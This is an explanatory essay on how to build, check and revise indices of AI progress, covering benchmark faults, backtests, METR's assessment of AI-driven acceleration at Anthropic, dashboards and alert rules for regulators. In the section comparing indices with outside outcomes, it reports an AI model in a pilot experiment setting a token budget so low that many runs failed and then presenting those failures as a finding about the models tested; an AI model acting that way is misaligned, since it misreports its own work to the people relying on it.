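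Benchmarks with known faults are another obvious group to drop. When Zhu removed six suspect anchors, one estimate of the yearly fall in prices shrank by almost half. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch AI's latest benchmark reviews had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and that there was too little information to judge four others.

The same newsletter lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the ECI in late October, up from 164 in September, when it was 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra. That revision was as large as Astra's September lead, and a gap no larger than an ordinary revision shouldn't be reported as a lead.

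### Compare the index with outcomes outside it

An index can pass every internal check and still measure the wrong thing, so it should also be tested against an outcome that people care about and that the builder didn't use to fit it.

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI compared its benchmarks with its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders applied the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure, because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models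 it was testing.

The November round is a harder test for the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were nearly tied at the top of the ECI.

The gap is large, but the test has few tasks. If there were again 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. A gap of 17 points would then be suggestive but not conclusive.

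Tests of professional work also disagree with each other. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although it was weak at software engineering. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task.

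OpenAI's comparison left out nine of the 122 tasks for Fable. The omission probably doesn't explain the result, since Fable would have needed to score about 75 points higher on those nine than on the rest to close the gap. A tie on the ECI is therefore a reasonable summary of opposing test results, but it would mislead someone choosing a model for work like Epoch AI's.

Retiring tasks can also distort an outside check. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it makes sense if the goal is to see what models still can't do, but including the task at 100% would raise a 65% average over 11 tasks to 68%. If graders keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay flat for years while AI takes over more of the work.

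A widening gap between benchmarks and real work distorts an index of growth, but a constant gap does not. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This seriously challenges the use of benchmark trends to forecast useful work. However, four months is a short period, and Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, where the evidence for faster progress is strongest.

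Company revenue is another outside outcome to check an index against. Todd calls it the hardest "benchmark" to game and reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

Suppose one company's revenue grows 10-fold every year and another's grows 3.5-fold, and the faster-growing company starts with a tenth of their combined revenue. Total revenue then grows 4.2-fold, 5.1-fold and 6.6-fold in successive years, although neither company's growth has sped up. Someone using total revenue to check an acceleration in an index would wrongly take this as confirmation. Comparing growth within each company avoids this error.

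### Test forecasts on later data

A curve with more parameters usually fits past data better. A quadratic includes the straight line as a special case, so it can never fit the same data worse, even if progress has been perfectly steady. A fairer test is how well each curve predicts data that the builder didn't use to fit it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a good model for this check. It follows four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with $t$ as the time in years since the first observation:

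| Curve | Formula | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new pace when reasoning models arrive |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two lines with one break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
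| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Capability becomes infinite at time $t_0$ |

The test uses an expanding window. Epoch AI fits each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, predicts the later points and measures the error. It then adds one observation and repeats the process. The main error measure covers the points in the six months after each cutoff:

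$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \hat y_i\big)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is an actual score, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $n$ is the number of points.

For example, suppose the best scores in five successive quarters are 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the next two are 112 and 116. A straight line fitted to the first five predicts 110 and 112, so its errors are 2 and 4 and its RMSE is 3.2. Adding later quarters to the fit makes the line steeper, but its predictions remain too low for as long as the faster pace lasts.

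Epoch AI chose the six-month period before looking at the results, which prevents the choice of whichever period gives the most interesting answer. It also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can create a false trend:

- Only models that set a new record when they came out.
- Only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- The best score available on each day.
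- The same daily series, with straight lines drawn between records.

Drawing lines between records is meant to stop more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Finally, Epoch AI checked whether leaving out a single release, or a tenth of the daily data, changed which curve did best. If the best curve often changes, the data aren't enough to identify it, and a builder should report all the curves that could still be best, as Epoch AI did.

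Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best curve across them was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models started with a one-off jump in capability and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI attributes this to recent training not having focused on WeirdML's setting, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and training by trial and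 reward works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to grade may not have sped up as much.

The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures overlap. For example, the ECI includes some of the mathematics benchmarks. The forecasting periods also overlap. Epoch AI's test of the ECI starts in June 2024 and the study came out in April 2026, so at most three separate six-month periods fit between them.

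The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models before they existed. Ho and colleagues ran a more realistic backtest by extending the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. The forecast slightly underestimated the next year's progress, and every model that later raised the frontier was a reasoning model. Backtests can rule out curves that would have failed in the past, but not the possibility that a new kind of model is about to change the trend.

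### Test whether a change of pace would be noticed

A steady index is not evidence that the pace of progress is unchanged if the index would look the same after that pace doubled. A builder can test for this by computing the index on simulated data in which the true pace is known.

Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capabilities improved steadily and then sped up on a chosen date, while benchmarks grew harder at a constant rate. They generated benchmark scores for these models, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one break to the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

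With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a doubling.

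The method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated data contained none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If there is a 10% chance that progress has really doubled in speed, and the method catches 90% of real doublings, only about 21% of the accelerations it reports would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right.

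A builder who wants fewer false alarms has to wait longer to detect a change in pace. A leading model's interval is 6.5 points wide. If the ECI's pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the index would take nearly six months to rise that far above its old trend. A 30% acceleration would take about a year and a half, and a 20% acceleration more than two years. A modest speed-up can therefore go undetected in an index like this for a long time, even if people inside AI companies notice it.

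Noise also tends to rise when models reach the top of the available tests. Timothy B. Lee makes this point in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) about METR's very imprecise estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. A builder should therefore run the simulation with the noise level of the newest models, not the average over the whole history.

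Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in real data in April 2024, when frontier progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set. Epoch AI later found a similar 90% acceleration in the ECI, also in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

The April date is odd, because reasoning models arrived only that autumn. The shape of the fitted curve may explain it. If capability suddenly jumps by $J$ points and then grows faster, two lines that must meet at the break will meet too early, by

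$$\frac{J}{b_2 - b_1}$$

years, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the yearly slopes before and after. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of only 3.3 points moves the break from September back to April. So the date of a break is poor evidence of its cause.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's version of the ECI

A single new data point can be hard to judge, as with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's internal adaptation of Epoch AI's method covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the two sets of benchmarks, so Anthropic's numbers aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

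On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos looked like about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders who converted the score to Epoch AI's scale got about 161, close to the existing trend.

The scaling error accounts for part of the difference. Epoch AI puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, but Anthropic had wrongly set it at 130. If a score of 161 contained the whole error, the corrected score would be 158.6, a difference of about two months of progress. The interval for the October model is wide, though, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 156 to 161. The conversion may also have already removed some of the error.

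But the error can't explain why Mythos stood out on Anthropic's own index. Stretching the scale also stretches the gains of earlier models, so a jump equal to six months of past progress is still equal to six months after the stretch.

Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index includes more agentic and coding tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. Todd considered agentic coding more important for detecting whether AI was starting to speed up its own development, and so gave more weight to Anthropic's index.

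A commenter on Todd's article objected that both readings use the same data. According to the commenter, Ramez Naam's chart, which put Mythos near the trend, only converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale. If so, the chart contains no new test results for Mythos and can't show what a broader set of tests would have found. That would weaken an argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, where the AI critic Gary Marcus cited the chart as evidence that Mythos was not far off trend on "a broader measure".

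The conversion adds other companies' models to the comparison, which may be its main value. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI. Six months of progress in two months is four months more than expected, or 4.7 points at the recent pace. If Anthropic's earlier models trailed the frontier by about that much, Mythos would be a big jump for Anthropic but an ordinary step for the field.

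Todd considered four possible causes of the jump: a fluke or catch-up, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make long tasks suddenly easier, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. The first two seemed the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing model size that quickly. The effect of faster research seemed too small to explain the jump. Todd cited an estimate that AI had made the researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, but the jump implied a threefold speed-up.

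Todd estimated that Mythos had a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability, longer than any of METR's tasks, so METR's time horizons couldn't settle the question. The most useful test was whether the next few models would also be above the trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

Later data came from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an investigation of more than eleven weeks, in which METR staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

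METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes the benchmark estimate behind this conclusion, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

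The estimated pace of progress depends heavily on which models are in the data. According to Zvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off step and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but the unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic's estimate was about 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, and Globaia attributes METR's higher figure mainly to newer unreleased models. This strengthens the case for a real change of pace, but outsiders can't run the same test on the public ECI.

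Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of doing the analysis. All of these estimates showed a speedup, but its size depended heavily on the method. The estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis included all developers' models.

METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case Anthropic's own series is presumably the better guide. The public evidence isn't enough to choose between them.

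METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It could test that explanation because it had compute data separate from the capability scores. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

Employees' reports of their own productivity are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. If those figures were accurate and researchers' time were the main limit, progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

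The assessment also has a narrow scope. METR warned that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Epoch AI described the same limitation in April. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

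The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to METR's estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will consider the threshold met when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said it might meet it imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic already had.

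The benchmark estimate alone can't settle that disagreement. Treating the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Cotra's reading is still reasonable, because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and because METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, no current capability index is precise enough for a threshold of exactly 2.

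## Choosing a set of indices for monitoring AI progress

Anthropic's threshold depends only on the pace of AI progress, but most people who follow AI need to know more. With only one number, a forecaster, a regulator watching for a sudden change of pace, and a national statistical agency would each miss different information.

Forecasters need to know which part of a prediction was wrong. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. In a single composite, the last two errors would have partly cancelled each other out.

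A regulator relying on a composite could miss a change of pace, because faster capability growth and a slower fall in prices can offset each other and leave the composite almost flat. The regulator also needs to know what people can do with cheap, widely available models, which an index of the best model's score wouldn't reflect. Mantell and Stewart describe an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

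A statistical agency needs a price index to turn spending into quantities. If spending on AI rises 50% and the price at constant quality falls 40%, the quantity has grown by a factor of $1.5/0.6 = 2.5$. Dividing spending by a composite that mixes prices with benchmark scores and chip sales would not give a quantity.

### One composite or a dashboard

*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) criticises "mashup" indices, composites for which theory gives so little guidance that their producers can choose the components and weights almost freely. Gross domestic product is also a composite, but its weights are market prices. By this standard, an average of capability, price and compute is a mashup, while a price index weighted by what buyers spend on each AI model is an ordinary composite.

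Ravallion's main complaint about mashup indices is that they hide their trade-offs. The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Since 2010 the UN has multiplied the three parts, so a very low income shrinks the credit for living longer. Ravallion calculated that one more year of life expectancy was worth about $0.50 of yearly income per person in Zimbabwe's HDI, $5.51 in Liberia's and almost $9,000 in the richest countries'. Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to match the HDI of the next-lowest country.

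A geometric index of AI progress has a similar property. With equal weights on affordability and time horizon, doubling the time horizon offsets doubling the price. This implies that the longer horizon is worth an extra 10 cents to someone who pays 10 cents a task and an extra $10,000 to someone who pays $10,000 a task.

Members of the team behind the 2010 HDI replied that the index was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs don't represent values. Ravallion answered that any weighted index sets a value on one component relative to another, and that users should be able to see those relative values.

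Defenders of composites reply, more practically, that people will combine the numbers anyway. A minister with four charts still has to decide whether AI progress is speeding up, and will probably go by whichever chart moved most. That choice implicitly weights the charts, but nobody can inspect or dispute the weights. Ravallion accepts that a published composite could start a useful debate about weights, but he saw little sign of this with the HDI, whose three parts had kept equal weights for 20 years.

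A publisher should probably make the separate series its main product and add a tool that lets readers apply their own weights and see the trade-offs. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member mentions a similar plan to let users who disagree with the team's choice of benchmarks pick their own subset.

Combining indicators is easier to defend within a single block, such as capability, but it still relies on assumptions. The Worldwide Governance Indicators use a statistical model that gives more weight to sources that agree with each other, which Ravallion warns makes sense only if every source measures the same thing and their errors are unrelated. The ECI's weights also assume one underlying ability, which is another reason to publish the field indices next to the general one.

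A high correlation between the results of two sets of weights is also only weak evidence that the choice of weights doesn't matter. The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with an alternative version, yet one country was about 50th in one and 80th in the other.

### What the OECD and Stanford sets leave out

The OECD keeps its nine scales separate and rates AI on each at the highest level where it performs robustly and reliably. The scales are based on human abilities, which change little over time, so they should remain usable long after today's benchmarks have saturated.

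However, the ratings change slowly. Experts settled the published ratings in November 2024, nine months before GPT-5, and the OECD planned the first update for early 2026. The five-level scales also measure pace poorly, since AI could improve for two years within a level and then appear to jump. These limits matter less for planning education or estimating which jobs AI could affect, and the OECD (2026) has since mapped the scales to occupations. But a regulator couldn't use the set to detect an acceleration within a few months, and it doesn't cover prices or compute.

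The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) instead tracks AI through the economy. Its AI Economic Indicators, launched in June 2026, have three dashboards. One uses payroll records to track jobs and wages in occupations exposed to AI, and another tracks how many workers and firms use AI. The third, the Takeoff Tracker, monitors for signs of explosive economic growth.

The Tracker in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps 12 indicators separate, including productivity growth, interest rates, capital's share of income and electricity generation. For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, allowing for deviations that persist for a while. They then simulate what would have happened after 2019 if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent one-year average above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild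 evidence of takeoff, and above the 95th as strong evidence.

The Lab rates two indicators as strong evidence of takeoff, three as mild evidence and seven as neutral, and finds no decisive evidence. Even with no real change, 12 independent indicators would have a 46% chance of producing at least one strong rating. So a dashboard needs a rule for how many signals are enough to indicate a real change, just as a composite needs weights.

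The two strong ratings also don't show that anything has sped up. They went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and R&D in private fixed assets, and the Lab says both are continuing their historical upward trends. A continuing trend can earn a strong rating because the researchers compared the measures with a flat 2010 level, which they chose so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. That comparison suits the question of whether the economy is moving towards one run mostly by capital, but it is the wrong test for a regulator who wants to know whether the pace has changed.

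The Lab left out the ratio of capital to output, one of the indicators the economist William Nordhaus proposed, because takeoff could raise or lower it. Chip rents have the same problem in an index of AI progress. The Lab also left out leading indicators as too speculative, so the Tracker would probably show a transformation of the economy only once it was under way.

### Four series that answer different questions

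Neither set follows what AI can do and what it costs from month to month. A publisher could fill that gap with four series, each in a headline and a damped version:

| | Frontier capability | Capability at a fixed budget | Quality-adjusted price per task | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Points on a latent capability scale with two anchor models | The same points | Index, 100 in the base month, with changes in logs | H100-equivalents, agents served, and dollars per chip-hour |
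| Frequency | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly for chips, monthly for rents |
| Headline rule | Best score of any released model | Best score within $1, $10 and $100 per task | Lowest cost per completed task at each of several fixed levels, averaged in logs | Capacity of all chips sold; on-demand rent shown separately |
| Damped version | Average of the best models from the three leading developers | The same average within each budget | Second-cheapest developer at each level, change over 12 months | Growth over four quarters; rent on one-year contracts |
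| New entrants | A model enters once it has four scores between 10% and 90% | A model enters when it goes on sale | New levels join once a year, after an overlap month | A chip enters when it ships |
| Published uncertainty | 90% interval, and the probability that the leader is really ahead | The same, for each budget | Range across capability estimates, with and without the oldest benchmarks | 90% interval, and the size of past revisions |

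The three-developer average keeps one company's release from looking like a step for the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's best score had been 168 before Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The headline record rose 5 points, from GPT-6 Astra's 169, but the average would have risen by 2. A large gap between the record and the average means that one developer is pulling ahead.

An index of capability at a fixed budget should cover several budgets because the score can change sharply from one to the next. Among Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest and highest effort settings and GPT-6.1 Sol, the best score on the Intelligence Index is 35 at a budget of $1 per task, 55 at $2 and 58 at $11. A publisher who had chosen only the $1 budget would report a jump from 35 to 55 if GPT-6.1 Sol's cost per task fell from $1.27 to $0.99. A version restricted to models that anyone can download would serve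 the regulator worried about the Firefox attacks.

The price series has to keep the mix of old and new capability levels constant, because prices fall much faster for newly reached scores. At the rates Epoch AI found, an even mix of new and two-year-old levels gives an average fall of 2.93 a year in natural logs, or about 19-fold. If the publisher stops adding levels, the measured fall slows to 4.7-fold a year within a couple of years, even if the market behaves as before.

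Using the second-cheapest developer's price prevents a single cheap model trained on the test questions from distorting the price series. However, it also misses a real price cut until a competitor matches it, so the headline version should keep using the lowest price.

The compute block keeps its indicators separate because they measure different things, and averaging them with capability would hide the early warning they can give. The damped version uses four quarters because chip sales follow chip generations. Mantell and Stewart mention signs that growth in quarterly additions has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull between generations. A national regulator would also want a split by country, since about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

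### Replacing benchmarks and publishing revisions

A publisher should start looking for a replacement when the best models reach about 80% on a benchmark, and stop running new models on it at about 95%. At 14 ECI points a year, the best models would take about six months to get from 80% to 95% on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI and about 17 months on WeirdML. A retired benchmark's scores should stay in the fit because they link older models to newer ones.

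A publisher needs to act more quickly when a benchmark has faulty questions. Epoch AI replaced the first version of FrontierMath with a second, and now uses corrected scores from the first only for models that haven't been tested on the second. When a new version replaces an old one in an index without a latent scale, the publisher needs to link the two using models scored on both (an overlap splice), ideally ten or more models of very different ability.

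Some test questions have to stay private, or developers may train on them, deliberately or not. The publisher can write more questions than the index needs, use a new subset each year and release the retired ones. It can also test each model on public and private questions of equal difficulty. With 200 questions in each set and scores near 50%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a model that scores 15 points higher on the public set was probably trained on some of those questions. Questions sent to a closed model pass through its developer's computers, so the publisher needs an agreement that the developer won't keep them.

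Revisions can change a series as much as new models do. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and 169 in November. Between those dates, Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. New benchmark results may account for the rest. Subtracting September's record of 166 from November's 174 gives a gain of 8 points, but using the November data for both scores gives 5.

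Small technical choices also affect an index. The statistical model can't fit a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes it to 99.9% before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) questions this step. The log odds of 99.9% are 6.9 and those of 99.99% are 9.2, which puts the two scores 11 ECI points apart on ARC-AGI's curve. An AI model's ECI also depends on its other scores, so the effect on its ECI should be smaller.

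Given all this, the publisher should:

- keep every past version of the data available, including the score each model had when it first appeared
- split each revision into the effect of new scores, new or removed benchmarks, and changes of method
- change the method at most once a year, and publish results from both methods for six months
- calculate growth only between dates in the same version.

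The last rule is the one that readers are most likely to break, so it should appear next to the chart.

### Forecasting questions that depend on a revision

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, lets people bet on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The possible answers are ranges 5 points wide, such as 170 to 175. Fable 5.2 scores 174, so an upward revision of 1 point, the average effect of November's change of method, would move it into the next range even if no new model were released.

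A revision can move a score across a boundary, as happened in the autumn when Claude Fable 5.1's score crossed the one at 165. The set of benchmarks has also grown, from 37 when the question's author wrote the rules to 41 at the time of Epoch AI's *Overview* and 59 more recently. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the values of the anchor models "may be revisited". If new data stretched the scale by 5%, a score of 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5, would become 175.2, or 25.2 points above it.

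The question's rules don't settle what happens if Epoch AI changes its method. The person resolving the question must use the latest official scores even after such a change, but may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous if they have "changed their meaning". A new method could fall under either clause, so two honest people could resolve the question differently.

The rules also exclude results that cost more than paying people to do the same work, while Epoch AI takes each model's best score at any setting. The highest official score might therefore be one that the rules exclude.

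A better rule would name the exact data release, such as the first one after 31 December, and the version of the method. Epoch AI publishes the ECI's code, so a question writer could require the version in use when betting opened, run on the latest scores. The old method may have known faults, but for a bet, a slightly worse number from a method everyone agreed on in advance is preferable to a better one chosen after seeing the result.

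A survey of experts had the same problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. But the benchmark's problems change over time, and models may score lower on later sets, so whether AI reached the 2030 forecast years early depends on which set is used. The experts were almost certainly too pessimistic, but it is unclear by how much.

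### When to raise an alert

A regulator should also fix the alert rule before seeing the data. As an illustration, suppose the frontier normally gains 3.5 points a quarter (14 a year), measured gains vary around that average with an assumed standard deviation of 2.5, and each quarter's error is independent. The regulator wants to know when the pace has doubled to 7 points a quarter.

The simplest rule raises an alert when one quarter's gain is above a limit. Another rule raises an alert when a running total passes a limit. Each quarter, the regulator adds the gain minus 5.25, which is halfway between the normal and the doubled pace, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. With gains of 6, 8 and 7 points, the total goes to 0.75, 3.5 and 5.25, so a limit of 5 triggers an alert in the third quarter, although no single quarter's gain was extraordinary.

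| Illustrative rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter's gain above 6 | 1.6 years | 5 months |
| One quarter's gain above 7 | 3.1 years | 6 months |
| One quarter's gain above 9 | 18 years | 14 months |
| Running total above 3 | 6 years | 7 months |
| Running total above 5 | 19 years | 11 months |

The running total is better when the regulator wants few false alarms. With a limit of 5, it gives false alarms about as rarely as the 9-point rule and detects the change three months sooner. But no rule here is both fast and reliable, since cutting the delay from 11 months to 5 makes false alarms about 12 times as frequent.

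The rule would perform worse in practice. A regulator who applied it to four independent series would get about four times as many false alarms, or one every five years instead of every 19. The rule is also poor at detecting smaller changes. If the pace rose by 30%, the average gain would be 4.55 points a quarter, still below the 5.25 subtracted each quarter, so the running total would tend to fall back to zero. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be gradual, but its own tests assumed a sudden break. To detect gradual speed-ups, a regulator would have to subtract less each quarter and accept more false alarms.

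How much delay to accept depends on what an alert leads to. If someone only reruns the leading models on private questions, checks the damped series and asks developers for recent data, a false alarm every couple of years does little harm, and the regulator should choose a sensitive rule. If an alert triggers legal restrictions on developers, the regulator should require a second, stricter test. That test could require the running total to exceed 5 on both the headline and damped capability series, calculated from a single version of the data. The 8-point gain measured from September's 166 would have added 2.75 to the running total, more than half of the limit, while the correct gain of 5 points would have added nothing.
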